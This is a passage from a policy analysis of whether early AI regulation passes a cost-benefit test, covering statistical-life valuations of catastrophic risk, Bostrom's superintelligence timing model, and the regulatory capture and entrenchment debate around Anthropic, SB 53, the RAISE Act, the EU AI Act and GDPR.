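The dollar value comes from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It summarises how people trade money against slightly better odds of survival, not the price at which anyone would agree to die.

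Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can look at people's behavior, such as how much extra employers must pay them to do dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies also discount future benefits by 2% to 7% a year.

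### Two attempts to price catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley ask what the United States should pay to avoid a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over a century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Ord's figure for AI is the product of p and q, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then ruins humanity's future. Spread evenly over the century, the three risks together come to about 1.85% per decade. That gives the average American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

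Their remedies include vaccine development, a network that checks waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
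2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

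The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, because Shulman and Thornley don't derive it. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the current evidence, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package costs more than it is worth if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points.

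The calculation also has little to do with regulating AI companies, since at most $10 billion of the money goes to AI, and it pays for research on safety and governance. Still, that spending is easy to justify because, on the same cautious assumptions, it would only have to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins by comparing AI to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

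Jones then models a society that spends part of its income on safety for a decade, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. In the baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Half of that risk is beyond anyone's power to remove, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones calculates that the society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, and tests how this changes with the inputs:

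| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Society also values one future generation | 29.5% |

He also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs, but zero in 33%, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Lowering the initial risk to 0.1%, with the other baseline inputs unchanged, also reduces the best level of spending to zero.

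These percentages look too high for Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost the average American about $134,000. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth $33,000 per person, about a quarter of the cost. The model seems to treat ten years of income as one year when comparing it with the value of a life, which is measured in years of consumption. With that corrected, the baseline would support no spending, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

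The $100,000 figure still holds, because it depends only on the value of a statistical life and a 1% risk. But it is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody has data on how much of the risk spending can remove. Jones's assumptions may also be too pessimistic about small sums. They imply that the first $10 billion would cut the risk by only about 1 in 800,000. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and the first large sums spent in a neglected field could well reduce the risk by more than that.

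### What a rule has to achieve

Neither study estimates the value of a law, but the same method can be used to do so. Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving early (p) and, if it does, a 5% chance of killing everyone (q), and that a law would reduce that risk by 10% (r). The law would then cut each person's risk of death by 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. At $10 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth $10,000 per person, or $3.3 trillion for the United States.

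If each of the three factors is ten times smaller, the benefit is a thousand times smaller, or $10 a person and $3.3 billion for the country. Someone who thinks the first estimates are too high and someone who thinks the second are too low may disagree only moderately about each factor, but they will disagree enormously about what the rules are worth.

The costs of three kinds of rule might look as follows. They are rough illustrations, not estimates for any actual bill.

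- Under a disclosure rule, 20 developers each spend $10 million a year for ten years on documenting and publishing their safety tests. That comes to $2 billion, or about $6 per American.
- Under a licensing scheme, developers need permission to train or release the most powerful models. If fees, staff and late products cost $10 billion a year for ten years, the total is about $300 per American.
- Under a five-year pause, the country loses growth. If AI would have added one percentage point a year, Americans are 1% poorer in the first year and about 5% poorer in the fifth. The losses add up to 15% of a year's GDP, or about $12,750 each, and incomes stay lower after the pause until the economy catches up.

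A disclosure rule and a pause would remove different shares of the risk, so the table shows the share, r, that each would have to remove to be worth its cost.

| Rule | Cost per American | r needed if p = 20% and q = 5% | r needed if p = 2% and q = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $6 | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| Licensing | $300 | 0.3% | 30% |
| Five-year pause | $12,750 | 13% | Impossible |

Disclosure passes under either set of probabilities if it reduces the risk even slightly, though its r would be zero if nobody read the reports. Licensing is easy to justify under the higher probabilities, but under the lower ones it would have to remove nearly a third of the risk, which is a lot to expect of a new agency. A pause fails under the lower probabilities because even removing the entire risk would be worth only $1,000 a person, less than the pause would cost. Under the higher ones, it needs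 an r of 13%. A well-enforced pause might achieve that, but the table leaves out several of its costs. The table also leaves out any harm the three rules might do to competition.

### From small risks to everyone's death

These calculations take the price people put on small risks to themselves and apply it to the death of everyone. Willingness to pay cannot keep rising in proportion to the risk, because someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death doesn't have $10 million to avoid certain death. Economists often measure willingness to pay at risks of around 1 in 10,000. The worked example uses a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is not very far from that evidence. Jones's 1% risk is further away, and at that level the price already exceeds a year's income.

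*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of lawsuits over particle accelerators that might conceivably destroy the Earth, criticises an earlier calculation of this kind by the judge Richard Posner. Posner valued a life at $50,000, based on what people pay to avoid low-probability risks, and put the accelerator's benefits at $250 million a year, a number he admitted was arbitrary. The study objects that the analysis isn't robust and questions the use of small risks to price a life. Posner's price is 1/140 of the lowest one Shulman and Thornley use, so two analysts using the same method could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same accelerator.

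The death of everyone also differs in kind from many separate deaths. A person who dies in a car crash usually leaves behind children, friends and a country that carries on. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that destroying all of humanity is therefore more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. This seems right, so the standard figures omit part of the harm. But the paper also treats permanent ruin as an infinite harm, which brings back Pascal's wager. A government that reasoned this way would have to forbid anything that could conceivably lead to extinction, and it would have no acceptable option if the ban could conceivably lead there too.

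A finite correction is more useful. Jones adds concern for one future generation, which has the same effect as tripling the value of a life. With that value, the pause in the table needs an r of about 4% instead of 13% on the higher probabilities, and it still fails on the lower ones. Valuing a life at Posner's $50,000 instead of $10 million makes the r that each rule needs 200 times as large. Disclosure then needs an r of just over 1% on the higher probabilities, so it still passes there, but it no longer passes on the lower ones.

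### What delay costs in lives

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses the complaint that counting the harm from a catastrophe, but not the benefits of running the risk, leads to overly cautious advice. The paper accepts this complaint as partly fair. With AI, the benefits could include saving a great many lives.

Nick Bostrom, who wrote the dialogue between Pascal and the mugger, develops this point furthest. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) examines when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be best for people now alive. People are not safe without it, since about 170,000 die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

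His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which means living about 1,400 more years on average. An immediate launch with a chance x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

which is true for any x below 97%. The striking result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

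This model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But in the model each person has a 2.5% chance of dying of something else during the year and missing a launch that would probably have succeeded, a loss of about 2 points. The gain and loss nearly balance, so the best delay is only eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, waiting a year gains about 5 points and loses little more than 1, and the best delay is over nine years.

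*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays for other combinations:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

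At the 5% risk used in the worked example, the model never supports a delay of even a year. Binder's earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), similarly found that taking a risk of a few per cent could easily turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. In his later models, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then wait some months or a few years before full deployment, longer if the system fails its safety tests. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, similarly reads Bostrom's paper as saying that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky. A government following this advice would prepare to pause later rather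 than pause now.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy and that he would not endorse its narrow moral view as the whole truth. His table also supports waiting for years in many cases, including most of those with an initial risk of 50% or more.

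Small changes to the assumptions make the delays much longer. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the basic model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Every launch then came at least four years later. In the case with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years. Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough that extended lives without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, but another reader complained that he never estimates how likely one is.

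The model's death rate is also too high for short delays. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day are about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. With a rate of 0.8%, his formula gives a delay of nearly 11 years instead of eight months. That is too long, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age, but the correct answer for this case is probably years rather than months.

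Delay would still lose lives that AI could have saved, and the worked example can include them. Rules that cut everyone's risk by 1 in 1,000 save 8 million lives worldwide in expectation. On the example's figures, there is a 19% chance that AI arrives early and goes well. If it would then prevent a tenth of all deaths, each year of delay loses about 1.2 million lives in expectation, and seven years of delay cancel the benefit. If it would prevent all deaths, as Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years nearly implies, eight months of delay cancel it. A pause that removed half the risk instead of a tenth could last five times as long in either case. A disclosure rule would cause almost no delay, so these losses barely affect the case for it.

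### Catastrophes that regulation could cause

A long pause would probably delay a cure for cancer. Regulation could also cause a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent, though this is unlikely. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire.

Several of them concern who builds advanced AI. A pause in one country could shift the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. For an American law, the usual worry is that China would take the lead. Bostrom thinks it is unclear which developer is ahead now and that any lead is a few months, so a one-sided pause of several years would easily erase it. Losing the lead would become a catastrophe if the new leader took less care or used the technology to dominate others, and the American law would then have a negative r.

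Other dangers come from the state that does the regulating. A pause that exempted national security would push AI into military programmes with less public oversight, where a small group might use it to seize power. Enforcing a worldwide ban would take powerful surveillance and control, which Bostrom fears could drift towards totalitarian rule. A temporary ban could also become permanent. Even a weaker law could do damage if companies focused on paperwork and neglected the real risks.

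If rules have a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and the same chance of causing an equally bad one, their expected benefit is zero before compliance costs. Supporters of the early-arrival argument cannot dismiss the risk of causing a catastrophe as far-fetched, because they are asking governments to act on a probability of that size.

### When opposite dangers cancel out

One version of the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, with regulators and AI systems in place of gods, is that the two kinds of catastrophe cancel each other. On this view, a law might save humanity, but it might also lead to tyranny, and since both catastrophes would be immensely bad, perhaps neither should count.

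The objection is sound when nobody can give a reason why a law is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. The two possibilities then deserve about equal weight, and ordinary costs and benefits should decide. Doing nothing can also end in catastrophe, so if the extreme outcomes cancel, a cheap rule with modest everyday benefits, such as fewer fraudulent products, still passes a cost-benefit test. The objection therefore doesn't support doing nothing, though critics of regulation sometimes use it that way.

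Once there is evidence about how a catastrophe would happen, the chance that a law prevents one and the chance that it causes one rarely cancel out. The rival gods in Pascal's wager offset each other only because their rewards are infinite, and here the losses are finite. If a law has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equal one, nine-tenths of its expected benefit remains. If the second chance is 1 in 500, the law does more harm than good on average.

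A long national pause would give researchers time to make AI safer, but it would also give rivals time to catch up. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on how close the rivals are when the pause begins. It is much harder to explain how requiring companies to publish safety tests would lead to a dictatorship or hand China the lead, provided they can withhold details that would help others copy or misuse their models.

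Unlike Pascal, a legislature can also change its options, by redesigning a rule to remove some of its dangers. A pause that ends after six months unless lawmakers renew it is less likely to become permanent. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese developers were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. This would reduce the danger of losing the lead, but China would have to agree, and no American law can make it do so.

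## How could early rules favour the companies already ahead?

A rule can do more harm to the public than to the companies that obey it. If compliance drives out smaller rivals, customers may pay more for worse products, and fewer companies will control a powerful technology. Critics of early regulation suspect that this harm is the largest part of C, the extra cost of acting now.

A rough calculation shows why they could be right. Suppose Americans spend $200 billion a year on AI, and weaker competition raises prices by 1%. Over ten years they pay an extra $20 billion, or about $61 each. A disclosure rule's direct cost was only $6 each, so even a 1% price rise makes the rule 11 times as expensive. With p at 20% and q at 5%, the rule would then need to remove 0.07% of the risk instead of 0.006%, which is still very little. With p at 2% and q at 0.5%, it would need to remove 6.7%, which is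 a lot to expect from published reports. These figures are somewhat too high, because the part of the extra money that goes to shareholders isn't lost to the country.

### Entrenchment without capture

Entrenchment and regulatory capture can each happen without the other, though people often call both "capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends rules or regulators to serve itself instead of the public. An honest agency that demands expensive tests from every developer will entrench the richest ones even without any lobbying. And an industry that captures its regulator may use its influence to weaken rules for everyone, which doesn't entrench any company.

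The simplest cause of entrenchment is a fixed cost, which is about the same for companies of every size. Suppose lawyers, paperwork and outside testers cost each company $5 million a year. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue, first with no exemption and then with an exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
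|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0 |
| $499 million | 1% | 0 |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company pays a thousand times as large a share of its revenue to comply as the biggest does. If the smallest company's profit margin is 10%, the cost uses up all its profit. The exemption solves that problem, but a company just above the threshold still pays 100 times as large a share as the biggest, and it may be the biggest company's most promising competitor.

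The exemption also gives a company just below $500 million in revenue some reason to stay small. If it grows from $499 million to $501 million, it owes $5 million a year. At a 10% margin, it then has to reach about $550 million before it is as profitable as it was just below the line. This matters less for companies that grow very fast. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, said annualised revenue at Anthropic, the AI company he runs, grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. At that pace, a company gets from $500 million to $550 million in about two weeks. A slower company could be stuck near the line for years, unless lawmakers phase the duties in.

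Licensing adds delay. A startup with $60 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month can last a year, so a three-month wait for approval uses up a quarter of that time. An incumbent can keep selling its existing model while it waits. But if only the most advanced models need approval, the leaders wait while their followers catch up, so the effect depends mainly on which companies need approval.

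Standards can favour incumbents too, especially early ones, because in a new field the leading companies' practices are often the only ones legislators can copy. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". According to its opening findings, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. They had therefore done much of the work before the law existed, while a newcomer that grows into the law's scope has to start from nothing. Each company writes its own framework, however, which leaves some room for unfamiliar methods.

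### How industries capture their regulators

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or fixing prices. A few companies each stand to gain a great deal, so they hire experts and attend every hearing, while millions of customers each lose a few dollars and have little reason to read the bill. Officials therefore hear much more from the companies, and this can sway them even if nobody takes a bribe.

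The imbalance is worse in AI because developers know far more than officials about what their models can do. Under SB 53, the largest developers send the state summaries of their own assessments of the risks from using their models internally, on any reasonable schedule they choose. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar duty, but the regulator must agree to the schedule. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the largest developers also pay the New York regulator's costs. This spares taxpayers, and the companies can't refuse to pay, but an office funded by only a handful of companies might come to worry about losing one.

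Captured rules often have sincere supporters too. Bruce Yandle, another economist, illustrated this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument for the laws, and the bootleggers could quietly reward them. In AI, the Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are companies that would gain from the rules. A developer whose founders sincerely fear a catastrophe can be both. The danger is greatest in the details of a rule, because companies with a stake in them study them closely, while people who care only about the rule's purpose may ignore them.

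Delaying regulation doesn't remove the risk of regulatory capture. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen to $65 billion by August 2026. If the leading companies keep growing, they will probably have more influence over a law written in 2030 than over one written now. Legislators who act in a panic after a disaster may also rely more on the companies' advice.

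### The accusation against Anthropic

Anthropic is the company usually accused of seeking rules that would favour it, because it has asked for regulation more openly than its rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. The dispute seems to have grown out of Anthropic's support for SB 53. No other major AI company publicly backed the bill, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and OpenAI said only after it passed that it could "live with it".

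In March 2026, Sacks made a more precise complaint on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media watchdog, quotes him as objecting to a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell AI chips. He allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but still called its strategy a form of capture because it would create "moats" that new companies could not cross. He was describing entrenchment, though, since the effect would be the same even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere.

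Anthropic later proposed something like the regime Sacks feared. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the company's proposal, the government could block the most advanced models if they failed independent tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this proposal with Sacks's preference for "permissionless innovation" and targeted safeguards.

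By September, Sacks was arguing that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Liability would avoid a queue for approval, but it can also favour large companies. They can survive a billion-dollar judgment that would bankrupt a startup, and they can more easily afford lawyers and insurance.

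The argument resumed in August when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic flatly denied it. The story is hearsay, and the argument about regulation doesn't depend on it. Baker's broader concern, according to a report on the trading platform Webull, was that concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and governments could be more dangerous than distributing it widely. Kahn reports that Sacks repeated the capture charge and called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Sacks predicted long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China.

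Supporters of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make a related complaint. In July 2026, Google and OpenAI signed a letter by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in support of such models. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as alone in defending the closed business model that all three developers depend on.

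The regulatory adviser Eric Miller argued in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person startup could not manage complex compliance requirements. If open models disappeared, business customers would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. Miller compared this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

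Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to private control itself. Anthropic had changed a model's behaviour without telling users, then reversed course after researchers complained. Konwinski objected that the company had assumed the decision was its to make, and wrote that "good intentions are not a governance system". His argument supports outside rules at least as much as it counts against them, because a company can make such decisions freely when no law constrains it.

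### Amodei's reply and the restaurant comparison

Amodei replied to Baker on X in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited as evidence the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. He also said that the testing Anthropic had proposed to the federal government would be stricter for frontier models than for those behind them. Anthropic's preferred version of a slowdown would apply only to the very best models.

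Amodei is right that rules requiring leading companies to do more testing can help challengers. If a leader has to spend three more months on tests, its followers get three months to catch up. But slowing down hurts each leader less when the others must do it too, and it might also spare them all an expensive race. A shared delay could therefore suit the leaders better than he suggests, especially if it is too short for followers to catch up.

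He also argues that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power. If a company must spend $1 billion on training before it can compete, a rule that costs $5 million to follow adds only 0.5% to that. The argument is weaker for developers who find cheaper ways to train, since compliance is a larger share of their costs, and they may be the ones most likely to challenge the incumbents.

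Amodei also supports a proposal by Demis Hassabis for an AI body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers and is funded by its member firms. Such a body could probably hire better experts than a government office, but it would bring the companies closer to writing their own rules.

Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, defends regulation by comparing AI with ordinary industries. He repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he notes that this is less true since California passed its law. Kahn accepts that food safety rules somewhat limit the number of restaurants and are probably easier for big chains to follow. But the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he argues that diners are better off with the rules. He makes the same case for cars, where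 he thinks regulation is not the main reason a few companies dominate.

The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but restaurants are an easy case because there are so many of them. If rules closed a tenth of San Francisco's restaurants, 2,700 would remain. If five companies can build frontier models and a rule keeps out a sixth company, customers lose a much larger share of the possible competition. The car industry has fewer competitors, so it is closer to AI. But American carmakers certify for themselves that new cars meet federal safety standards, and the safety regulator does not approve each design before sale, so the example supports common standards better than it supports a licence for every AI model.

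### Who has to comply?

Whether the exemptions protect small companies depends on the wording of the laws. The table shows where the main duties begin. "Operations" are the calculations used to train a model.

| Law | Basic duties begin | Heavier duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | The developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
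| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23 operations | Above 10^25 operations, or when the European Commission designates the model |

Amodei wrote that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. This is wrong for a startup that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a startup must publish a short transparency report with facts such as the release date and intended uses, and it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also may not retaliate against whistleblowers. But Amodei's claim is nearly right in practice, because these duties are light and only large developers have to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments. California can also seek the law's civil penalties only from large developers,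 though employees can sue a smaller one over retaliation.

New York adopted the same arrangement in two steps, with Governor Kathy Hochul signing the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments define large developers by the $500 million revenue test instead of by computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The change helps startups that use a lot of computing power but earn little.

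Morrison Foerster notes that the amendments also lowered the maximum penalties. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones at most $3 million each instead of $30 million. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.006% of that revenue. Capture can take the form of leniency, so the tenfold cut is consistent with capture, but we would also expect it from a governor who wanted to match California's law.

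The state laws don't apply to most AI startups. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The laws in the two large states are nearly identical, which saves companies money because they can use much of the same paperwork in both, but New York allows 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident.

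The European rules cover much smaller models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 operations as a guide to what counts as a general-purpose model. That is a thousandth of the American threshold and typical of a model with a billion parameters. The thresholds depend on computing power, with no exemption for low revenue. Even small developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Above 10^25 operations, a developer must also evaluate its model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. A startup can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but these extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

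Companies that adapt existing models are less affected, because they take on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, they have to document only their own changes. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a trade association's guide, says that the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 but left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the same package extended some simplifications to slightly larger companies. Amodei's defence thus fits the American laws much better than the European one.

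### Open models and wider rules

Revenue exemptions help independent open-weight developers, who may earn little from models they give away. In Europe, developers of free and open-source models are also exempt from some documentation duties, but they lose that exemption once a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations or the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. They then have the same duties as competitors with closed models, but may not have the income to pay for them.

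A mandatory safety test could be even harder on open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the same tests for sufficiently capable open and closed models. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters on its own servers and try again. An open-weight developer can't rely on such filters, because users can remove them. The same test would therefore be more likely to block an open model. That may be justified if open models are more dangerous, but their developers would struggle to see the rule as neutral.

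Amodei also wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, so restricting it would protect the leading companies more directly than almost any testing rule. He presents distillation as a national security issue, and it may be one, but legislators should still ask for separate evidence of the danger, since a general concern about AI safety does not establish it.

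Exemptions for smaller companies can also shrink. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require further legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes. New York's regulator may consider additional reporting requirements without a new law, and the European Commission can lower its threshold. In October 2026, Sacks said that Anthropic had written a draft federal bill and that the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

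Being able to revise a threshold is useful because a fixed one will cover more startups as computing gets cheaper. California's review is supposed to keep the strictest duties on well-resourced frontier developers. But a startup that plans to grow for five years cannot be sure that today's exemption will last, and its investors may see that uncertainty as a drawback.

### What a company's interest proves

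Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* advises scepticism whenever the head of an incumbent company asks for more regulation. That is a good reason to read the proposal carefully, but it doesn't show that the proposal is bad. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from laws that require them, and the alarms still save lives. Anthropic's rivals also have interests. Sacks and Baker are investors, and Nvidia sells chips to open and closed developers alike. Rejecting arguments from anyone with a stake in the outcome would exclude most people in this dispute.

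A different rule might reduce the same risk without giving incumbents an advantage. If the cost of testing is the problem, for example, the government could pay for small developers' tests. A company should have little objection to that if it cares mainly about safety, but would have a reason to resist if it wants to keep competitors out.

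## What is the evidence that regulation entrenches incumbents or gets captured?

Some of the best measurements of how a technology law affects competition come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It limits what companies can do with personal data and covers any company that handles EU residents' data, from Google to a student with one app. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. Large and small companies had to meet the same demanding rules, so economists could study the effects on both.

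### A third of the apps disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It found that more than a third of the available apps left the store when GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new launches fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular, reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year, fell nearly as much as the total. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a cost that stops half of all launches also stops about half of the successful ones.

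Janßen and colleagues then used a model to estimate that, in the long run, GDPR would reduce consumer surplus (the value users get from apps beyond what they pay) by 32%. This is a projection, because the data end 17 months after the law took effect.

They also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The developers' most common complaint was the administrative burden, which 85% mentioned.

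GDPR may not have caused all of this. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study has no control group and probably overestimates how many apps left because of the law. Without a control group, the study can't separate GDPR's effect from anything else that drove apps out of the Play Store in the same months. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that apps outside the law's reach are hard to find, because it applies to developers worldwide. Their survey supports the direction of the effect more than its size. If only one developer in seven removed an app, it seems unlikely that GDPR alone removed a third of all apps, although developers who had quit the business could not answer the survey.

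The study also counts apps without measuring whether the largest developers gained market share. It is evidence that a broad rule can greatly reduce innovation, a harm that belongs in C, but it is only indirect evidence of entrenchment.

### Websites kept Google and dropped its rivals

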